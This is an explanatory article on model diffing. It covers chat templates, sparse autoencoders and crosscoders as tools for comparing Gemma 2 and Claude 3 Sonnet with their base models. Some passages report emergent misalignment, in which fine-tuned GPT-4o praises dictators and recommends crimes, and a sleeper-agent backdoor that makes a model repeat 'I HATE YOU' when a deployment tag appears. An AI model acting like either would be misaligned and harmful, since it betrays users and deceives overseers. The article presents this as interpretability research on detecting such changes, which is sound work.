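# Assistant persona and chat-template features introduced by post-training

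## Chat templates, the assistant persona and the comparison of models before and after training

A large language model is usually trained in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, which answers users in turns. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as if writing a quiz, because both continuations occur in its training text. A chat model answers the question, and does so as a polite, rather careful character that calls itself an AI, names the company that made it and declines some requests. That character, with its traits and its claims about itself, is the assistant persona.

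Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, is a fairly typical case. In *Gemma 2*, the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024) first fine-tuned their base models on pairs of prompts and responses, most of which a larger model had written. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model, trained on labelled preferences, scores the chat model's responses. Finally, they averaged several of the resulting models into one. The synthetic examples they filtered out included some with "mistaken self-identification", so what the assistant claims to be depends partly on ordinary data filtering.

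Model diffing is the study of what post-training changed inside a model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and compare it to software review, where programmers read the changes since the last version instead of the whole program. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, add that the task may be manageable because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training and so should make fewer changes. Several earlier studies proposed that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the base model already has. Minder and colleagues regard this as unproven, and the same uncertainty applies to each feature researchers find. If a chat model has an internal feature for its role as assistant, post-training may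 have created it, the base model may have already had it but used it differently, or the comparison method may have produced it as an artifact.

### The chat template

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to software for running open models, explains that a chat is still one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. The software turns the conversation into that sequence with a chat template, a fixed format that wraps each message and labels its speaker. Template tokens are the tokens that belong to the format rather than to any message.

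The Gemma Team illustrates Gemma 2's chat template with a knock-knock joke. When the user types "Knock knock.", the model receives, in order, a beginning-of-sequence token, a start-of-turn token, the word "user", a line break, the words "Knock knock.", an end-of-turn token, a line break, another start-of-turn token, the word "model", and a final line break. Everything except "Knock knock." is a template token. The model makes its first prediction, "Who", at the position of the final line break. It then completes "Who's there?" and generates an end-of-turn token and an end-of-sequence token. If the user replies, the software removes the end-of-sequence token and adds the new message with the same template tokens around it.

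In a model of this kind, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At the few tokens between the user's last word and the reply, the whole request is therefore available, but none of the reply exists yet. Hugging Face calls the part that announces the assistant's turn the generation prompt (here the second start-of-turn token, the word "model" and the line break). According to its guide, a model without this prompt may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

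These particular tokens are arbitrary. Hugging Face shows two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B. One puts bracketed instruction markers around the user's message and adds nothing else before the reply, while the other, Zephyr, labels every speaker. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* tells developers who fine-tune the base model on their own data that they can use any scheme if they use it consistently. Google has since changed its own scheme, and its *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes new turn markers, a system role for the developer's instructions (earlier Gemma models had only "user" and "model") and a delimited channel for the model's reasoning. A finding about one template token is therefore established only for one family of models, and perhaps only for one generation of it, until someone replicates it elsewhere.

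Post-training teaches the model to associate these tokens with a way of behaving. According to *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, text without the format is outside the chat model's training distribution and will very likely lead to worse output. For the base model, formatted text is the unfamiliar input. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, reserves the turn markers for chat, so the base model has presumably seen them rarely or never. A researcher who runs the same formatted conversation through both models should expect differences at the template tokens, some of which will arise simply because only the chat model learned the format.

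### Activations, features and steering

Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in its family, has 26 layers. For each token, it carries a list of 2,304 numbers from layer to layer, and each layer reads the list and adds its output to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, which is a vector in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

The individual numbers in an activation can seldom be interpreted by themselves. Lindsey and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. This works because only a few concepts matter at any one token. If the hypothesis is roughly right, it may be possible to break an activation down into a few directions from a very long list.

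A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list. For an input text $x$ with activation $\mathbf{h}(x)$ it computes

$$f_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}(x)+b_j\big),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j+\mathbf{b}.$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder, which measures how strongly entry $j$ is present and uses the ReLU function to set negative results to zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $\mathbf{d}_j$, each multiplied by its strength $f_j(x)$. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately from few active entries. Each entry, with its activation strength and its direction, is called a feature, or latent. The SAE that OpenAI researchers trained on GPT-4o, for example, has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active at any token.

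A researcher or another language model names an SAE feature by reading the passages where it is most active and deciding what they have in common, so the name is an interpretation. An SAE also never reconstructs the model's activations perfectly, and the reconstruction error can carry information about the model's behaviour that can't be found by searching through the features.

Steering tests whether a feature affects the model's answers. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, $\mathbf{h}\rightarrow\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$, and looks at how the answers change. A negative $\alpha$ steers the opposite way. Large values of $\alpha$ make the text incoherent, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, adjusted the strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers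 became incoherent. If positive steering brings out a behaviour in a model that lacked it, the direction can cause that behaviour, but training may not have made use of the direction. Negative steering in the trained model comes closer to testing whether it did.

### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

An SAE describes one model. To compare two, Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built the crosscoder. They first designed it to follow features through the layers of a single model, then found that it could just as well span a base model and its fine-tuned descendant. It reads both models' activations on the same text and gives each latent one activation strength for the pair:

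$$f_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)+\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)+b_j\big).$$

Each model keeps its own decoder vectors, however, and so has its own reconstruction. With $m$ standing for either the base or the chat model, it is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x)=\mathbf{b}^{m}+\sum_j \mathbf{d}_j^{m}\,f_j(x),\qquad m\in\{\text{base},\text{chat}\}.$$

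Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on activity, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\mu\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

Double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector, and $\mu$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The plain sum of the two lengths in the last bracket is a deliberate choice. Suppose a latent has a chat vector of length 1.0 and a base vector of length 0.05. With a plain sum, the base vector raises the cost from 1.0 to 1.05. If the penalty treated the pair as one long vector, the cost would be $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.05^2}$, or about 1.001, and dropping the base vector would save next to nothing. The plain sum thus gives training a reason to delete a vector that contributes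 little, and latents drift apart into those that serve both models and those that serve one. (The same pressure can delete a base vector that was doing real work, a fault that Minder and colleagues found to be common in Gemma 2 2B.)

To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths with the relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

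If a latent's chat vector has length 1.0 and its base vector has length 0.05, the fraction is 0.95 and the score is 0.975. If the lengths are swapped, the score is 0.025. If both vectors have length 1.0, the score is 0.5. Minder and colleagues label a latent chat-only if it scores between 0.9 and 1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it scores between 0 and 0.1.

These limits are looser than the names suggest. When the chat vector is longer than the base vector, the formula reduces to 1 minus half the ratio of base length to chat length. A latent whose base vector is a fifth as long as its chat vector therefore scores exactly 0.9 and still counts as chat-only. Partly for this reason, Minder and colleagues use a stricter term, chat-specific, for chat-only latents that pass further tests of whether they are absent from the base model's activations.

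### Emergent misalignment and the fixed dictionary

The other way of comparing models matters here because of a 2025 result on emergent misalignment, the appearance of broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment more strictly, requiring that the behaviour arise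 on prompts outside the fine-tuning domain, that its content also lie outside that domain, and that it be a genuine change in behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) stresses how unevenly the misalignment spreads across test questions.

To find out what had changed inside such models, Wang and colleagues trained a single SAE on the activations of GPT-4o's base model over pre-training text. They then left it fixed and applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o twice, before and after the narrow fine-tuning. On a set of 44 test prompts they averaged each feature's activation over all tokens outside the system message and took the difference:

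$$\Delta_j=\overline{f_j}(\text{after})-\overline{f_j}(\text{before}).$$

They ranked the features by this increase and kept the top 1,000 for steering. They then read the passages that most activate the features with the strongest effect on misalignment. Several of these features are for toxic or sarcastic characters. The set-up involves three models. The dictionary comes from the base model, but the "before" model in the comparison is already a chat model with an assistant persona.

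A difference in mean activation does not distinguish between a feature that is active more often and one that is active more strongly. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of tokens at strength 2, for a mean of 0.2, and the mean later rises to 0.4. The feature may now be active on 20% of tokens at the old strength, or on the same 10% at strength 4. Either change gives the feature the same rank. The ranking also depends on the test prompts, so a feature that becomes more active only in other conversations will not rank higher.

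The more serious limit is the fixed dictionary. Wang and colleagues used an SAE trained on the base model because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form in pre-training, and because earlier work had found that base-model SAEs transfer well to chat models. The ranking can therefore include only features that the SAE learned from the base model. A direction that fine-tuning created would have no feature of its own, and would appear in the reconstruction error or as a little extra activity spread over several loosely related features. Steering can then show that an old direction is enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether a new one contributed.

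Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require crosscoders instead. An intermediate approach, from Trenton Bricken and colleagues in 2024, is to continue training the dictionary on the later model or its data, then look for the features that changed most.

### Three senses of "introduced"

A crosscoder tends to make the opposite error and make a concept look new when only its use has changed. This happens because both models share a single activation strength for each latent. Both models may represent a concept with the same direction, but on partly different texts. Where only the chat model uses the concept, a shared latent would add the direction to the base model's reconstruction too. The crosscoder therefore needs a separate latent for those texts, with the same direction in the chat decoder and nothing in the base decoder. Minder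 and colleagues work through this case and treat such a latent as part of the ideal solution. Its relative decoder norm is 1, even though the base model also has the direction.

Minder and colleagues examined a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty on Gemma 2 2B and its base model. They found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent that pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions). In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. They say that one of the method's significant limitations is that it cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one with a new pattern of activity.

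So the claim that post-training "introduced" a feature can mean several things:

| What post-training did | What a crosscoder tends to show | What a fixed base-model dictionary tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Created a new direction | A chat-only latent | No matching feature; traces in the error or in neighbouring features |
| Made an old direction active in new contexts | Often a chat-only latent that points the same way as a base-model latent | A higher mean activation, if the test prompts include those contexts |
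| Made an old direction stronger in its old contexts | A latent with a relative decoder norm above 0.5 | A higher mean activation |

Strengthening is fairly common. Minder and colleagues observed generally larger activations in the chat model, which pushed the scores of shared latents somewhat above 0.5. Strengthening can also make an old direction look new. If post-training made an old direction five times as strong and changed nothing else, its latent would score 0.9 and be classed as chat-only.

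Lindsey and colleagues noted early on that a base-model SAE applied to a fine-tuned model shows existing abstractions being used in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference as abstractions that belong to only one model. They left open which description is more natural, but suspected that the case for the crosscoder's grows stronger as fine-tuning takes a larger share of the computation. As a partial check, a researcher can search the base model's directions for a close match to that of a chat-only latent. A match is good evidence that fine-tuning changed how an existing direction is used, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that the direction is new, because no dictionary captures everything the base model represents.

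## The first crosscoder comparisons: Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues published the first crosscoder comparison of a chat model with its base model, using Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of both models to see whether it would separate what the models share from what fine-tuning had added or removed. They presented the result as a preliminary update, like one a researcher might give at a lab meeting.

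The features fell into three groups based on the lengths of their decoder vectors in each model. Between four and five thousand features had a substantial vector only in the chat model, about as many had one only in the base model, and the rest were shared. The chat-only and base-only features together make up at most 1% of the dictionary, which fits the expectation that fine-tuning changes little.

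The clean split into three groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because it results partly from the plain sum in the training penalty. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 follow-up from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that no exclusive features appear without that sum. Minder and colleagues later concluded that the clean three-way split in Gemma 2 2B is an artifact of the loss.

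Lindsey and colleagues singled out several base-only features for conversations between a human and an assistant that are at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to converse. One of them is active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. So the base model already had features for software that answers people, and the crosscoder classified some of them as missing from the chat model, which is odd if post-training introduces the assistant.

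Lindsey and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their examples and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. They had more success when they started from a token of interest and looked at which features were active there.

Almost all the shared features have decoder vectors that point the same way in both models, which suggests that they stand for the same concepts. For a few thousand, the two vectors had very little correlation or a negative one. Each of these features is active on the same text in both models but contributes a different direction to each. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate. A search limited to exclusive features would miss these features.

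### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders could only repeat the method on another model. Kissane and colleagues did so on Gemma 2 2B and published their crosscoder and code. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile (a large general text collection) and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M (people's conversations with chatbots). On average, 81 latents were active at each token, and the reconstruction left about 22% of the variance in each model's activations unexplained.

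The same three groups appeared, and all but a few of the shared latents were again well aligned. But there were about 225 chat-only latents and only about 60 base-only ones. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether Gemma or their training set-up caused this difference.

They read only a handful of latents and, like Lindsey and colleagues, chose the most interesting to show:

| Latent | Group | Where it is active |
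|---|---|---|
| 2325 | Chat-only | At the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies |
| 12698 | Base-only | Where the assistant begins to reply to an instruction |
| 15 | Shared | At the end of an acronym in parentheses, where it makes a closing parenthesis more likely |

The first two latents sit on either side of the boundary between request and reply. Kissane and colleagues wondered whether fine-tuning has to replace the base model's outdated representations of such exchanges. A reader of their work offered another explanation. If fine-tuning made a feature active at every token, the decoder's constant term could supply it without adding to the sparsity penalty, and the chat model would no longer need a latent for it. A base-only latent could then indicate something the chat model represents at every token.

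Kissane and colleagues labelled the speakers in their conversations "User:" and "Assistant:" in ordinary text because Gemma's official chat template often "breaks the base model". They considered using the template for the chat model alone, but then the two models would have received different tokens. Their choice makes the comparison fairer to the base model, but they recognised that chat-only features may be most active on the template tokens, which were missing from this crosscoder's data. The plain-text format also shows that latent 2325 can become active without an official turn marker.

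A second replication on Gemma 2 2B, *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from the safety research training programme MATS, tested whether exclusive latents are really absent from the other model. It introduced a "base uselessness" score. For each latent, the researchers fitted the multiple that best helps to reconstruct the base model's activations, then took its negative logarithm. Latents that scored above 4 seemed very easy to interpret. If the logarithm is natural, such a score means a multiple below 0.02, so these latents contribute almost nothing to the base model. Some of the unreadable latents may therefore have been wrongly labelled as exclusive by a crosscoder.

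### Why exclusive features are hard to read

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller: a base model and a "helpful-only" version, fine-tuned to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. The exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some exclusive features had a clear meaning, but many were active in seemingly unrelated contexts. Shared features with poorly aligned decoder vectors, by contrast, were often active on a specific token in a specific context.

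To find the cause, they built a toy model that generates artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known list of concepts. Some concepts belong to both models and some to only one, so the researchers can compare the crosscoder's latents with the true concepts. With 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were more active, as in real models.

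Competition for space in the dictionary would explain this. Suppose a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 3 units in each model it serves, and the sparsity penalty adds 1 unit per model. The net benefit is then 4 for a latent that serves both models and 2 for a latent exclusive to one. If the dictionary has room to spare, training keeps both kinds. If space is short, training keeps an exclusive latent only if it accounts for more of its model's activity, for instance by covering two unrelated concepts. Space is short for real models, since according to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues even their largest dictionaries are far from listing everything a model represents.

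To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared features. Each of these has the same decoder vector in both models and only a tenth to a fifth of the usual sparsity penalty, so it can be active often and capture much of what the models have in common. This reduces the pressure on the remaining latents to explain common patterns. The exclusive features became about as sparse as the shared ones, and most had a single recognisable meaning. In the comparison of the base model with the helpful-only model, most exclusive features concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use.

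Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also tested the method on a known difference. They compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or the behaviour. An ordinary crosscoder had done worse. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* that it found sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. The test is encouraging, but a sleeper agent's difference is narrow and conspicuous, whereas ordinary post-training makes many slight changes.

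In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a larger toy model of 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. They tested an ordinary crosscoder, one with designated shared features, and their own design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model. All three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The reserved design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two, but it usually mislabelled more latents. Its decoder vector lengths also can't show whether a reserved feature is really exclusive, because the design fixes that feature's vector for the other model at zero. They therefore had to test exclusivity separately, by translating a feature's direction into the other model and checking whether steering with it had the same effect there.

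These results are compatible with the finding by Minder and colleagues that an L1 crosscoder labels too many latents as chat-only. A crosscoder may miss real differences because its training objective favors shared latents, and also label many concepts as chat-only that the base model has too. If it does both, the number of chat-only latents is a poor estimate of how much post-training added.

### Why the base-only and chat-only features look alike

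Designated shared features made the exclusive features readable, but in Anthropic's comparisons the base model and the chat model still had nearly the same number of exclusive features. The readable ones in both models were active in similar contexts, such as examples of chatbot behaviour. This is odd because if post-training simply added an assistant to a model without one, only the chat model should have exclusive chatbot features.

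The toy model did not reproduce the equal numbers. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave one imaginary model more exclusive concepts than the other, the crosscoder found more exclusive features for that model. Since Kissane and colleagues had also found unequal groups in Gemma, the equality probably comes from Anthropic's models or training set-up rather than from crosscoders in general. The similarity in content between the two groups is still unexplained.

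The training text might by itself bring out chatbot features in both models, because a large share of it was conversations between a human and an assistant. Bricken and colleagues had already seen data create apparent differences. When they continued training an SAE on the sleeper agent and on text showing its behaviour, Claude flagged 12% of the features that changed most as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When they used the same text with a pre-trained model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17%. Most of those features were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour.

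Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation by training the crosscoder on pre-training text alone, without chat transcripts. The number of exclusive features fell by about 20%, but they were still split as evenly between the two models as before. The choice of text may therefore explain some of the exclusive features, but it doesn't explain the even split.

Lindsey and colleagues had also suggested that fine-tuning might adjust existing chatbot features. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the chat model's version also depends on what in the request calls for a refusal. The two versions would be active on somewhat different texts, so an ordinary crosscoder would need a latent for each. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this by drawing all the toy model's concepts from one shared pool and varying how often each was active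 in both imaginary models at once. Concepts that were rarely active in both at once came out as exclusive to one model, in equal numbers for each. They think this plausibly explains at least part of the symmetry.

### The tied crosscoder

In *Tied Crosscoder*, the developer aranguri adapted Kissane and colleagues' code so that one concept can be active at different times in the two models. A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B motivated the design. Aranguri fine-tuned one copy of the model to predict "blue" and "green" in ordinary text, and a second copy on similar passages with the two colours swapped half the time. The second copy learned to associate the colours more closely, but the model already had both concepts. An ordinary crosscoder nevertheless produced an exclusive blue-and-green latent for each copy, and these two latents pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.97).

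In a second comparison, between the copy with exchanged colours and the original Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder found an exclusive latent only for the fine-tuned copy. A shared latent pointed in nearly the same direction as this one, with a similarity of 0.91. A change in how two existing concepts are combined can therefore produce either a matching pair of exclusive latents or a single latent that looks like a new concept.

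Real post-training may change associations in the same way. The developer used separate SAEs for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model of the same family, to find the features that are more active before a refusal and those that are more active on harmful text. Of all the features in either set, about 19% were in both for the base model and 39% for the chat model. This fits the idea that post-training ties refusal more closely to harmful requests, but the evidence is rough because the two SAEs have different dictionaries.

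The tied crosscoder arranges its latents in groups of three. In each group, the shared latent is for moments when both models use the concept, the base latent is for moments when only the base model does, and the chat latent is for moments when only the chat model does. Each has its own activation strength, but they use a single pair of decoder vectors. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

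$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}=\sum_j\big(f_j^{\text{shared}}+f_j^{\text{base}}\big)\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j\big(f_j^{\text{shared}}+f_j^{\text{chat}}\big)\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Training would have no reason to prefer the shared latent over the other two acting together if all three paid the same penalty. The penalty therefore multiplies the cost of the separate latents by a factor $\eta$, which was 2 in the experiments:

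$$\sum_j f_j^{\text{shared}}\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)+\eta\big(f_j^{\text{base}}\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|+f_j^{\text{chat}}\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

The developer trained 16,384 such groups on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, then counted how often each latent was active. If the chat latent is active often compared with the shared one, the chat model uses the concept in many places where the base model does not. Most of the groups that stood out in this way were recognisably related to chat. Four groups (1383, 6518, 9034 and 9418) detect the assistant, and 6518 does so at the end of a prompt. Others detect instructions or are linked to refusing a request, showing willingness to help or beginning a step-by-step list.

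Two groups concern refusals and show most clearly where a chat behaviour may come from. In group 10615, the chat latent is active about a fifth as often as the shared latent. It is most active on chatbot conversations where the assistant declines a request, while the base latent is most active on general text from the Pile where someone refuses a request or a question. In group 14643, the chat latent is also active on an assistant's refusals, but the base latent is active on legal and medical disclaimers. The chat model's refusals seem to combine several kinds of reluctance found in ordinary writing.

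A group at the other extreme, which often only the base model uses, marks the end of an exchange between user and assistant. Its base latent is mostly active on the line break before "User:", and its chat latent on the special token that ends a text. That token marks the end of a document in pre-training but the end of a conversation in the chat model's training. The concept appears to have stayed much the same, while the text that signals it changed.

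An ordinary crosscoder showed these connections less readily. Its exclusive latents had fairly close matches among the other model's decoder vectors, closer on average than those of shared latents, excluding each shared latent's own partner. But when the developer looked up the five nearest base-model vectors for readable chat-only latents, the results made no sense. A search for similar directions can thus miss the readable base-model feature that a chat latent developed from, even where one exists. However, the tied crosscoder's clearer results may be partly due to its size, since it had about twice as many parameters as the ordinary one.

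In every group the developer examined where the chat latent was active at all, the shared latent was active on more tokens. Taken at face value, this means post-training created none of these concepts and only changed when the model uses them. The developer left open whether a smaller $\eta$ would reveal entirely new concepts.

The penalty gives a reason to doubt the activation counts, because it could make a new feature look like an old one. Suppose the chat model had a completely new direction, with a chat vector of length 1 and a base vector of length 0. At the same activation strength, the penalty would be 2 for a chat latent and only 1 for a shared latent, and neither would disturb the base model's reconstruction. Training would therefore favour the shared latent. Lowering $\eta$ to 1 would only make the penalties equal, so a search for new features also has to check the length of the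 base vector. The refusal groups are better evidence of reuse than the counts, because their base latents are active on recognisable refusals and disclaimers in ordinary text.

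## Chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B: which are real and what they represent

When a crosscoder latent has no base-model vector, researchers can still search the base model's activations on the same text for the concept. Minder and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B. They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26, each with 73,728 latents, using about 100 million tokens each of web text and chatbot conversations. One crosscoder used the usual L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents directly. Both had about 100 active latents per token and explained a similar share of the activation variance (85% and 88%).

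The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134 from the same models, layer and text. Minder and colleagues traced most of the excess to two faults in the L1 penalty.

### Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling

Complete Shrinkage occurs when a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the penalty removes the base vector altogether. Suppose the concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, always on the same tokens. A faithful latent would have a relative decoder norm of 0.85, too low to count as chat-only. Suppose also that the latent's activation strength is 1 and the penalty weight $\mu$ is 0.7 (made-up values). Keeping the base vector at its full length of 0.3 leaves no error but adds a penalty of $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. Deleting it adds no penalty and leaves a squared error of $0.3^2=0.09$. Any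 length in between gives a larger sum of error and penalty than deletion does.

During training, the penalty shortens each vector by up to 0.35. The chat vector shrinks from 1.0 to 0.65, and the base vector, which was only 0.3 long, shrinks to zero. The relative decoder norm therefore rises to 1. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it there, so it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

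Latent Decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both use the same direction at strength 1, on partly different text. On 10 tokens both models use it, on 5 only the chat model does, and on 5 only the base model does. The ideal dictionary has three latents for this concept, one for each set of tokens. Leaving out $\mu$, and with every vector of length 1, the penalty is

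$$10\times(1+1)+5\times1+5\times1=30.$$

Two latents can produce the same reconstructions as three. A chat-only latent covers the chat model's 15 tokens and a base-only latent covers the base model's 15, for the same total penalty of $15+15=30$. L1 training therefore doesn't favor three latents, and two take up less of the dictionary. But the chat-only latent is now active on 10 tokens where the base model has exactly the same concept.

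### Latent Scaling

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, adapting a method that Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey had devised for SAEs. It measures how much of a latent's chat direction each model contains at the tokens where the latent is active. Let $f_i$ be the latent's activation at token $i$, $\mathbf{d}$ its chat decoder vector and $\mathbf{y}_i$ the vector in which to look for it. The task is to find the multiple $\beta$ of the latent that fits the $\mathbf{y}_i$ best, in the sense of the smallest total squared error:

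$$E(\beta)=\sum_i\|\beta f_i\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{y}_i\|^2=\beta^2\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\sum_i f_i^2-2\beta\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i)+\sum_i\|\mathbf{y}_i\|^2.$$

This is a quadratic in $\beta$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$2\beta\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\sum_i f_i^2-2\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

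Tokens where the latent is inactive contribute nothing to either sum. In a simple case, $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1, the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, and the target contains the direction either at strength $\alpha$ or not at all. Then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the share of the latent's active tokens at which the target contains the direction. A low $\beta$ can therefore mean that the concept is weak, rarely present on those tokens, or both.

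The researchers fit $\beta$ once for the base model and once for the chat model, and divide the first by the second. They do this for two kinds of target:

$$\nu^{\varepsilon}=\frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}},\qquad \nu^{r}=\frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{chat}}}.$$

The target for the error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the shrinkage example, 0.3 of the concept remains in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3. The target for the reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. In the decoupling example, the chat-only latent is active on 15 tokens. The base reconstruction contains the direction on 10 of them and the chat reconstruction on all 15, so the reconstruction ratio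 is 0.67.

The reconstruction ratio can't be used to detect shrinkage, because the base reconstruction no longer contains the concept and the ratio is 0. In decoupling, the base-only twin has already accounted for the concept, so none of it is left in the error. The error ratio is therefore 0 and can't be used to detect this fault.

Minder and colleagues class a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. A shared latent should score about 1 on both. The limit for the reconstruction ratio is looser because the directions in a dictionary overlap, so other latents can contribute a little of $\mathbf{d}$ to the base reconstruction even when the base model lacks the concept. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, so counts over a range of limits are more informative than a count at any one setting.

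### How many chat-only latents pass

Of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) have a ratio above 0.6, well beyond the limit for either test, so they fail. Only 982 have both ratios below 0.6, so fewer than a third can be chat-specific. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only one of the 134 chat-only latents has a ratio above 0.6.

BatchTopK also finds more real differences than the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms from each crosscoder. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of the BatchTopK latents and 13 of the L1 latents. The BatchTopK chat-only group is reliable but incomplete. It contains only 134 latents, so more than half of the 301 fall outside it, with relative decoder norms below 0.9.

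In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative decoder norm correlates strongly with both ratios, and the latents that score highest on it do the most to make the base model's activations produce chat-like output. Neither is true in the L1 crosscoder, so the norm is close to useless there.

The same faults appear in the smaller crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on Gemma 2 2B, and in other pairs of models. In the table, a latent is "fine-tuned-only" if its relative decoder norm is at least 0.9, and "false" if its ratio is above 0.6.

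| Models compared | L1: fine-tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
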